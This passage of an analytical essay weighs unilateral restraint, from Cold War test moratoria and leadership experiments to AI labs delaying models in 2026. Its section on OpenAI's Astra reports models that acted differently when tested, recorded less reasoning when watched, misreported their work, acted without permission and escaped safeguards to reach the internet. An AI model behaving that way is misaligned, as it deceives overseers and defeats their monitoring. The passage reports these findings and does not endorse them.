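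Giving up a weapon can be a greater loss for an aggressive state than for a defensive one, because they want it for different purposes. A state that only wants to defend itself loses little by scrapping the bridging equipment its army would need to invade a neighbour, while a state planning an invasion loses the means to carry it out. Giving up purely defensive or obsolete weapons reveals little about a state's intentions, because both kinds of state lose about the same.

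The example also shows when Osgood's small steps can work. Suppose the state makes half the concession, at half the cost:

| Concession | Cost to a trustworthy state | Cost to an untrustworthy state | Worth of the answer | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 6 | 4 | Only the trustworthy state |
| Half, with a full answer | 1 | 3 | 4 | Both |
| Half, with half an answer | 1 | 3 | 2 | Only the trustworthy state |

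A small concession can be evidence of trustworthiness as long as the other side gives only a small one in return. Osgood's rule of matching concessions step by step is therefore sound, but it can still fail if the untrustworthy state thinks ahead. In the last row, that state would lose 1 by conceding. It would make the small concession anyway if it expected to gain more than 1 later from the other side's growing trust, perhaps through a chance to attack once the other side had lowered its guard. The initiator should therefore wait for the other side to make some concessions that require a large sacrifice before making any that would endanger the initiator if its trust proved misplaced.

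Going first is also risky, since the other side may not reciprocate. If the trustworthy state thinks the chance of reciprocation is p, its average gain from conceding is 4p − 2, so it concedes only if p is above one half. Two well-meaning states that are each 60 percent sure the other is hostile will both wait. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

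Many scholars doubt that such signals can work. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, expect even harmless states to compete. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on people in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence that people can interpret a concession that involves sacrifice in roughly the way the model requires. The experiment doesn't show whether governments do the same, which would have to be judged from the history of arms control.

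### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

An earlier attempt to stop nuclear tests without a treaty had gone badly. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The moratorium took effect seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the trouble in the accompanying talks to doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

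President John F. Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, announcing in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also said that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded five days later by announcing a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests during the talks. On 25 July, negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The next day Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

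The two governments then also reduced their production of material for nuclear weapons, their military budgets and their troops at the front in Central Europe. According to Russia Matters, they consulted informally before each announcement but neither negotiated the details nor verified the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed the months between the speech and Kennedy's death in November 1963. He thought the sequence fitted the theory well, because the Soviet Union had answered American gestures, tension had fallen, and a treaty had followed. But he called it only a partial test, because the steps were largely symbolic and slowed in the autumn, before either side had given up anything that would have altered the military balance.

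It is also hard to separate the effect of Kennedy's gesture from what was already under way. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and both had reason to want a treaty. They had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The United States also gave up little by halting its atmospheric tests, because it had carried out a large series of them in 1962 and could go on testing underground. So by Kydd's logic, a hostile America could have made the same offer.

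Khrushchev may have needed to know only what the United States was doing, not why. An atmospheric explosion scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, so each side could refrain from testing for as long as the other did and resume at once if the other cheated. Kennedy's promise made clear to the Soviet Union exactly what would keep the halt going. This kind of reciprocation is less ambitious than the one Osgood hoped for, but easier to bring about, because it does not require enemies to see each other differently.

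The treaty cleared the air of most fallout but did not slow the arms race much. The states that stopped testing in the atmosphere tested underground instead. A critical account in The New York Review of Books describes how scientists learned to do underground almost everything they had once thought possible only in the atmosphere. They used underground tests to perfect missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target, and weapons that shoot missiles down.

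### The moratorium that the United States did not match

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. The halt was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined it. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, eventually to the beginning of 1987, while the Americans set off more than twenty nuclear explosions. After another American test on 3 February 1987, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

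President Ronald Reagan's officials argued that the Soviet Union lost little by pausing its nuclear tests because it had just completed a busy series of them. In Kydd's terms, they were saying that an untrustworthy state would have made the same concession. The argument was strong in August 1985 but weakened with each extension of the pause, because a state racing to build better warheads would not willingly have stopped testing for eighteen months while its rival continued.

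The officials had another reason, which would have remained however long the Soviet Union held back. They held that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and it was developing new warheads and a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In the example above, the side that answered a concession gave up nothing by doing so. If a state would lose more by reciprocating than it gains from the other side's restraint, it will not reciprocate, even when it fully believes in the other side's good intentions.

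Gorbachev's moratorium did have one useful by-product, which was foreign monitoring on Soviet territory. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences allowed American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Western governments had argued for decades over whether Moscow would ever accept such monitors.

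The concessions that changed Western opinion came later, and in them the Soviet Union gave up much more. Under a treaty of December 1987, it destroyed more than 1,800 intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and admitted inspectors. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. A government that meant to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. Kydd's model, which he applied to Gorbachev's policies in this period, fits them much better than it fits the test halt.

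### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest reciprocal cut without a treaty was in tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and thousands of these weapons were spread across several of its republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the nuclear warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,150 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same.

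Gorbachev answered eight days later, on 5 October. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed these promises in January 1992 and added to them. By comparison, the first treaty to reduce the two countries' long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

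Nobody verified any of this, because the two sides exchanged no inventories, admitted no inspectors and signed nothing. Western estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 tactical warheads to nearly 22,000, so nobody outside Russia can say how many it destroyed. Current estimates of the Russian stock are between one and two thousand, which suggests a very large reduction, although age and lack of money would have forced part of it anyway. In 2004 American officials complained that Russia had not carried out everything it had promised, but without an agreed baseline or inspections they had little chance of proving it.

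The exchange moved quickly largely because both sides wanted to get rid of these weapons. American commanders had little use for shells that would have exploded on German soil, so the cuts to ground weapons were worth making even if Moscow did nothing. American ships were also easier to operate without nuclear weapons on board. Gorbachev wanted to bring the warheads under central control before a republic or a mutinous unit seized them. Because the United States gave up little, its cuts were weak evidence of its intentions, but they gave Gorbachev a political reason to act quickly on cuts he already wanted, without appearing to disarm out of weakness.

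Unilateral pledges are as easy to reverse as to make, because a state breaks no law by abandoning a promise it never signed. In 2023, Russia announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, and the US Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, from which Bush had removed such weapons.

### The testing moratorium in late 2026

The United States did not join Gorbachev's first halt to nuclear testing, but it did stop testing after his second, announced in October 1991. The last Soviet test was a year earlier, on 24 October 1990. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month pause on American testing, which President Bill Clinton then extended, and the United States has not tested since 23 September 1992. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States had less to lose by stopping. From 1994 it replaced underground explosions with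 a programme of supercomputer modelling and other tools to check that its warheads still worked, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. China joined the halt in 1996.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to make these national moratoria legally binding. As of September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have all ratified it. Nine of those have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Signatories still have some legal duty to respect the treaty, so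 their restraint is no longer purely unilateral, but none of them faces the inspections it would bring.

In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, saying they were already testing. American officials later accused China of a small underground explosion on 22 June 2020, and Russia of similar tests. China called the accusation "outright lies" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The evidence is inconclusive, because the treaty organisation's network found nothing on that date that looked like a nuclear test, but its head, Robert Floyd, said it can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. An American official told the Senate in March 2026 that the Chinese tests had yields in the hundreds of tons.

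Kennedy's halt was easy to keep because everyone could see whether the other side was keeping it. A low-yield underground test can go undetected, so a state that is holding back has trouble proving it. Its rival may then test in response to a violation that never happened, which means reciprocity can spread testing as well as restraint. Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that the United States would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage". According to *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, Russia likewise promises not to test as long as the United States does not, and threatens proportionate countermeasures if anyone does.

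The moratorium was still holding in early December 2026. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention testing, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it sets no timetable.

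Daryl Kimball, who directs the US-based Arms Control Association, warns in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that an American nuclear test would probably set off tests by others. He proposes that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary technical measures at their former test sites to show that nobody is conducting secret explosions. This addresses the right problem, because it would let countries see again that the others are holding back, but it requires cooperation that accusations of secret testing have made harder.

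### Setting an example

Unilateral restraint is often meant to influence peers rather than enemies. Governments that cut emissions early hope that others will follow, as do some AI companies that publish safety policies. Kydd's model is less useful here, because a country that declines to cut its emissions usually isn't afraid of being tricked and may simply prefer to leave the cuts to others.

Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) studied this problem in the laboratory in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*. A public bad is something that pays the person who does it but harms everyone in the group, as pollution does. Twelve groups of five people played a game in which they could invest in such a project. Each group played ten rounds with a leader and ten without, and the order varied between groups so that practice would not distort the comparison. In the rounds with a leader,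 one player decided first how much to invest, and the other four saw that decision before making their own. The leader could not punish or reward anyone.

Followers invested an average of 15 percent less in the harmful project when a leader set a good example than when there was no leader. The effect was statistically significant, and differences between participants cannot explain it because the same people played both versions. But followers still did 85 percent as much damage on average, so they fell far short of matching a leader who tried to stop.

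Van der Heijden and Moxnes also varied the cost of leading and found that a given example had a stronger effect when it cost the leader more. This resembles Kydd's result, even though nobody in the group was an enemy. Followers seem to take an example more seriously when the leader has paid for it. But leaders set better examples when leading was cheaper, so the cost that makes an example persuasive also discourages people from setting it. The effect of an example also seemed to have a limit, and it may fade with time.

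Public-goods games, such as David MacKay's game with the pot of money, give similar results. In these games, restraint means paying in. A meta-analysis by Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) found that in most such experiments, a leader who moved first raised both the group's contributions and its total earnings. Their explanation assumes that people dislike unequal outcomes, including those that favour themselves.

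For example, two players pay into a pot that grows by half before they split it equally, and the leader has already put in all her money. Each euro the follower adds becomes 1.50 and returns 75 cents to each player. He loses 25 cents and she gains 75, so the gap between them narrows by a euro. If he would pay more than 25 cents to remove a euro of unfair advantage over her, he contributes too.

In MacKay's version, with ten players and a doubled pot, a player who contributes a euro gets back only 20 cents of it and loses 80. If the other eight followers give nothing, a follower who contributes narrows the gap with the leader but falls behind the other eight. He has little reason to follow her until they do. Leading by example should therefore work best in small groups, and where those who hold back recover most of what they give up.

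Yu and Kocher (2020) list five studies in which leading by example raised contributions and several in which the effect was weak or statistically insignificant. In one of the latter, by Gächter and Renner (2018), the leader strongly influenced what followers gave at first and what they expected others to give. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had done than to the leader's latest contribution, and the leader could do little to correct a group that had started badly.

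### How far followers fall short

Followers in these games usually give more when the leader gives more, but on average they give less than the leader. How much less depends on the design of the game, so no single percentage applies to leadership in general. In MacKay's game, a leader who pays in all 100 of her euros gets 100 back if the nine others pay in 400 between them, or about 44 each. She then finishes with as much as she would if everyone had kept their money, even though the others gave less than half of what she did. Each of them would finish with about 156 euros, though, and she might feel poorly rewarded.

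If leaders react to that feeling, the shortfall grows. Suppose that followers always give 80 percent of what the leader gives, and that in each new round the leader matches what the followers gave in the last. If she gives 100 euros in the first round, she gives 80 in the second, 64 in the third and 41 in the fifth. She can keep contributions steady only if she accepts giving more than the followers. Real groups are less regular, but in experiments cooperation generally declines over the rounds unless players can punish each other.

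Giving leaders some power over followers helps. Güth and colleagues (2007) ran a version in which the leader could exclude a member from the group, and contributions rose more than when the leader could only set an example. A leader with this power, however, is no longer relying only on her own restraint.

### From students to states and companies

Most of these experiments used students, who played for small sums over an hour or two. The experiments are good evidence on cause and effect, because when the only change is that one player moves first and the others can see it, any difference in behaviour must come from that change. Causes are much harder to establish in real cases. If several countries cut their emissions after Norway does, they may be copying Norway, or they may all be reacting to cheaper wind power.

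*Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2013) reports an experiment in 52 rural communities in Bolivia, where residents pooled money to buy environmental teaching material for local schools. People gave more when their elected authorities went first. Leaders gave more when they had to lead than when they gave in private, and larger gifts by leaders drew larger gifts from others. Both effects were stronger when the leader held office. This suggests that an example has more influence when it comes from someone with standing in the community, and that the laboratory results are less likely to be peculiar to students.

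We should not expect the 15 percent effect from the public-bad game to hold for emissions or weapons. A student who follows a leader gives up a few euros of her own, while a minister or chief executive gives up other people's money and must answer to voters or shareholders for it. States and companies also decide in groups, and Charness and Sutter concluded in a 2012 review of experiments that groups tend to choose more selfishly than individuals.

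Rivals may also respond differently from players in a public-goods game. A player has no reason to want the others to be poorer, but a company may want its competitor's customers and a state may fear its neighbour's growing strength, so either can see a rival's restraint as an opportunity. The game also gives every player the same amount of money, whereas a dominant actor's example may not persuade a smaller one that thinks it lacks the resources to follow. Followers in the laboratory always know exactly what the leader did, which may not be true of companies or states.

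Real leaders have some advantages over students who lead in laboratory experiments. Governments and companies deal with each other for decades, and a follower that cheats this year may need the leader's goodwill next year. A large actor can also show that holding back is feasible, for instance by developing a cheaper method that others can copy, which a student with a fixed sum of money cannot do. In the Cold War cases, the side that reciprocated usually gave up something it could spare, as both sides did in 1991. In 1985 the United States valued further nuclear tests more than a halt, and eighteen months of Soviet restraint did not persuade it to stop testing.

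## Buying time by delaying or withholding a technology

An actor that holds back a dangerous technology can delay its arrival even if it persuades nobody else to hold back, as long as nobody else is ready to build it. The delay is temporary, and its value depends on how people use the extra time. For example, software companies can fix flaws in their products before a tool for exploiting those flaws is widely used.

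### How much time a delay gains

Suppose that the leading developer would reach a dangerous capability on a certain date, and that the next developer would reach it later by L, the length of the lead. The leader now puts off part of its work by d. Its own arrival usually slips by less than d, because its researchers carry on with other work in the meantime and make up some of the lost ground. If a fraction f of the delay survives this catching up, the leader arrives fd late. The capability exists as soon as either developer has it, so if the second developer keeps its pace, the first arrival moves back by

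min(fd, L),

the smaller of the two quantities.

If a leader postpones one project by six weeks while the rest of its research continues, so that f is 0.2, the first arrival is delayed by 1.2 weeks, or about eight days, provided the lead is at least that long. If a leader with a three-month lead stops all its work for six months, so that f is 1, the first arrival is delayed by only three months because the second developer gets there first. The lead limits the delay, as in the earlier example of three developers.

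The size of f depends mostly on what the leader stops. A company that postpones a training run still has its researchers, chips and earlier models, and can use them to prepare a better run. A company that limits its computing power has fewer ways to catch up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. In its model, capability depends on computing power and better methods, and finding better methods also takes computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of capability. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about methods is disputable, since it rules out AI that improves rapidly through better software alone.

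Some critics of pauses expect f to be close to zero. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, explains that they expect chips to keep improving during a six-month pause and companies to make the missed progress in one jump when it ends. Gradual progress seems safer, because people can find and fix faults in each system before a much stronger one arrives. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can return to where it would have been. A single developer can choose to resume slowly, though competition gives it a reason not to.

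The timing of a delay also matters. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come, and that a pause that ends before then may not lengthen that period and could even shorten it. A leader that uses up three months of its lead too early won't have them when a dangerous model is close.

### How a delay changes rivals' pace

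The formula applies when the second developer carries on as before. If the leader's delay instead pushes back the second developer's arrival by r, with r negative when the delay brings it forward, the first arrival moves back by min(fd, L + r). For example, if the leader is three months ahead and stops completely for six months, a second developer that speeds up by one month cuts the gain from three months to two. If the second developer speeds up by four months, the delay makes the technology, and its danger, arrive a month sooner.

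80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains why a rival might speed up when one company holds back. The rival can release better models and win customers, investors and the best researchers. More income pays for more chips, so customers who switch can end up funding faster research at the rival. There is some evidence that restraint helps rivals compete for customers. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei says that competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

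Restraint may instead attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in the practice once recruits told them so. He has an obvious interest in believing this. But in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI research. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the letter's warning that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that does slow down may lose fewer employees than it fears.

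A rival that learns from the leader's models can also slow down when the leader holds back. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", because followers also copy proven techniques and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The term comes from cycling, where riders save energy by staying behind the leader. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nothing to copy.

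These figures change the limit on how much time an American slowdown could gain. If every American company stopped and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the first arrival could come about seven months later. If Chinese developers slowed to the pace they could manage alone, the delay could be up to 14 months. The delay would probably lie in between, because they would keep what they had already learned.

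ChinaTalk distinguishes between withholding finished models from the public and cutting the resources put into research. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies keep each new model private for six months longer. Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. Cutting research resources does shorten the American lead, but by less than it might seem. The article cites an estimate that the top American companies have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. If each of the four doublings adds equally to that lead, companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months.

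The benefit of withholding a model shrinks if companies find other ways to prevent copying. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Copiers can still see how a model edits files and runs tests when it writes code, and coding is where Chinese developers seem to copy most.

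When one American company acts alone, its lead over the next American company is usually the one that matters. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems likely to extend that lead by slowing its own developers. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump said slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

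### GPT-2 and Google's unreleased chatbots

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It initially released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

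By then the last part of the delay had become pointless, because two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released a model of the same size in August. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and could do so partly because OpenAI had described its method in a paper. The delay kept a model of this size from the public for about six of the nine months. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm.

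Google held back for longer and for more commercial reasons. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and announced a capable chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021. Google didn't offer it as a product, partly because managers feared that false or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. Two of its leading chatbot engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

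OpenAI, which had less to lose than Google, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a design that Google had published. It became popular within days, and Google announced a competitor, Bard, less than ten weeks later. If Google would otherwise have released LaMDA in May 2021, its caution delayed the first widely used chatbot by about eighteen months.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

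In 2026 Anthropic withheld a much more dangerous class of models, called Mythos, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It first had these models in February, and until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, Constantin reports. Anthropic then made them generally available with stronger safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic announced the restricted programme in April under the name Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which the maintainers fixed, had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

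Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found still had no fix. Somebody has to confirm each report, write a repair and test it, and then millions of users have to install it. A few months of exclusive access therefore helps most with the flaws that defenders choose to repair first.

In early October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after it released one. This evidence covers only one ability and comes from a company that argues for keeping advanced chips from China, but it suggests that the leader had time to delay release. GLM-5.3 may also have caught up partly by learning from Mythos after its release, in which case withholding Mythos for four months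 delayed the Chinese model as well.

In the formula, f was 1 for public access, because nobody outside the programme could avoid the delay through other research. If no other developer offered an equally capable model before June, attackers had to wait the full four months. For AI research, f was close to zero, since Anthropic could use the finished model internally throughout. Withholding Mythos gave defenders a head start but did little to slow the development of stronger models. According to Amodei, it also lost Anthropic much of its lead over competitors.

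### The Astra model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by earning rewards. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

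Extra time doesn't help much if the tests that fill it are inconclusive. 80,000 Hours recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. The researchers who ran the tests found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

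In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 28 September it abandoned the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Researchers had found that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

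When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up less than the headlines suggested. At about the same time it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost a fifth of Astra's planned price and nearly matched it at writing code and operating a computer, according to *你放假，AI在进化* by 梁 (2026), a Chinese round-up of the week's news. OpenAI also hoped to reuse Astra's base model for further training. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers who would have had a new flagship model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on the planned release date.

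*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, praises the decision to pull the model but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business. An unreliable model would have served customers badly, so withholding it served both the company's interests and public safety. The case is therefore weak evidence that a company will hold back when it has something to lose by doing so.

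The same post urged Anthropic, then ahead with Claude Opus 5.5, to respond with restraint of its own by releasing no stronger model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol or someone else caught up. The launch of GPT-6.1 Sol met the first of these exceptions almost immediately, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Anthropic's November delay

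On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company moved the start from November to January, and that Amodei said it would wait longer if progress on safety fell short. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October.

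Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and during the delay it was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work can make the next model safer even if that model arrives no later than it otherwise would have. The formula includes only the time gained, so it leaves out this benefit.

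The time gained is probably small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company's other research continues during the delay, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Since the lead is longer than three days, a gain of two to three days out of 42 implies that f is between about 0.05 and 0.07.

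Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leads in AI are short. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic gives up that much of its lead in reaching dangerous capabilities only if f, the fraction of the delay that remains, is close to 1. If f is 0.06, it gives up less than three days. It may still lose a good deal commercially, because its next big model could reach customers six weeks late.

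The transfer of staff suggests that f is higher than the modelling implies, if the people who moved would otherwise have spent those weeks building stronger models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, KTVU reports. At that pace, a full stop of six weeks would hold back about as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have in 2025. Safety researchers would still get only six weeks, however, unless AI also speeds up their work.

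### The fourteen-day wait

On the same day, Anthropic announced an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The rule doesn't cover research on alignment, security and safety. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days.

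AI already does much of the work of building AI, so a better model speeds up research on the next one. The rule slows this process by making researchers wait to use a new model, although they can keep using the previous one. Unlike the pretraining delay, the waiting period applies to every new generation, and its effect builds up.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect on two milestones. The earlier is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The later is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

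| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for 14 days assume that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Those for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions the group acknowledges are generous. All four figures are medians of wide ranges. They imply a delay of about one waiting period for the earlier milestone and about two for the later one.

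Anthropic has promised only an experiment, which it could end well before the takeoff is over. If it kept the rule while its rivals ignored it, the delay would matter only if the company stayed ahead. A four-week delay fits within a lead of a few months, as long as Anthropic has not already used up that lead on other delays.

Amodei thinks the world needs much longer. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He estimates the American lead over China at a year at most, and the lead of one American company over the next is a few months. By the formula, then, Anthropic could not gain a year by stopping unless its rivals also slowed down, even if f were 1.

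Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But both agree that slowing down would be worthwhile and that a waiting period is a promising way to do it.

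### What OpenAI and Google did next

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed shared standards that developers would have to meet before passing each threshold. They said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

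OpenAI has strong reasons to use any time Anthropic gives it. Its annualised revenue was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). GPT-6.2 had a mixed reception, and the company was already preparing new models for markets such as cybersecurity.

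Google was also moving quickly, having released four Gemini 4 models in recent months. In an interview published on 29 November, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero". *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) also reports his promise that humans would keep overseeing the process. He called AI's help in improving its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). If Google immediately uses each new model to build the next while Anthropic waits two weeks, Anthropic's lead will shrink a little with every generation.

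That lead may already be short. *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that in early December Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra on a widely used independent index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had nearly caught up with the OpenAI model. The index covers only released models. Nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare, so a company that wants to hold back has to guess how much of its lead it can give up.

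OpenAI similarly complained in its essay that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. It decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. If other companies did the same, a leader could estimate L before deciding how long to wait.

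## The reasons given for holding back alone

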